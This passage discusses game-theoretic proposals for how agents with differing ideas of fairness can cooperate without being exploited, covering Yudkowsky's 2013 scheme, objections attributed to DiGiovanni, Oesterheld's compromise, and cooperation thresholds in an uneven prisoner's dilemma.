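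Yudkowsky proposed a way for agents to cooperate without sharing an exact standard of fairness in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (2013). Suppose mutual defection would give two players 8 each. You think 12 each is fair, but the other player thinks it should be 11 for you and 13 for her. Accepting her terms would reward her for a self-serving idea of fairness, but insisting on yours may leave you both with 8. Yudkowsky suggests accepting something like 10 for you and 11 for her. You would consider this unfair to you, but it gives her less than the 12 you consider fair, so she gains nothing by exaggerating.

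One commenter proposed giving each player what the *other* thinks that player deserves, which here means 11 for you and 12 for her. Both do better, and neither has a reason to overstate her own share. Others objected that a spiteful player could understate the other's share without losing anything. *Cooperative Oracles* develops Yudkowsky's idea formally by giving each player its own set of outcomes in which it does not feel exploited.

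A related suggestion is to demand a fair share and reject unfair offers more often the more unfair they are. In the demand game, an agent that sees a 9 could write 1 slightly less than five ninths of the time and 5 otherwise. The human would then average just under $5, less than he could get by writing 5. But DiGiovanni argues that this solves the problem only if nearly everyone adopts the same approach, or if the other player chooses a policy in response to yours. The human in Slepnev's game does neither, so the agent would average about 56 cents against him instead of the $1 it would get by always writing 1.

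Yudkowsky's scheme has a similar limitation. DiGiovanni imagines a player who expects the other player to back down if they make no arrangement. The first player may refuse to join a scheme that makes disagreement less harmful, because the other would then feel safe demanding more.

The players in Yudkowsky's example know each other's source code, so each can find out what the other will accept. Strangers with hidden programs can at most talk, and each has an incentive to misrepresent what it considers fair. Agents in separate universes can't talk, so each has to work out a standard that the other will also arrive at, then follow it without confirmation. In Oesterheld's compromise, every cooperator weights the others' values so that everyone's expected gains are equal, which works only if they all arrive at the same weights.

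An equal split is an obvious choice in the demand game, but the uneven prisoner's dilemma has at least four plausible answers. Two agents that share a decision theory may still choose different answers because, as DiGiovanni notes, they may describe the problem differently, notice different evidence or approximate the ideal theory in different ways. He still expects aggressive demands to be uncommon, because a wider range of agents will accept a symmetric bargain, and thinks that intelligent agents will probably avoid catastrophic conflict.

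The terms of the bargain also affect whether cooperation is worthwhile. In the uneven dilemma, player 2 gets 1.7 from a partner who follows the Nash solution, so if everyone else defects, player 2 should cooperate only if the probability of meeting such a partner is above 59 percent. Suppose 80 percent of partners are willing to cooperate, but only half of them would accept the Nash solution and the other half would defect unless they got better terms. Player 2 then has only a 40 percent chance of meeting a compatible partner and should defect.
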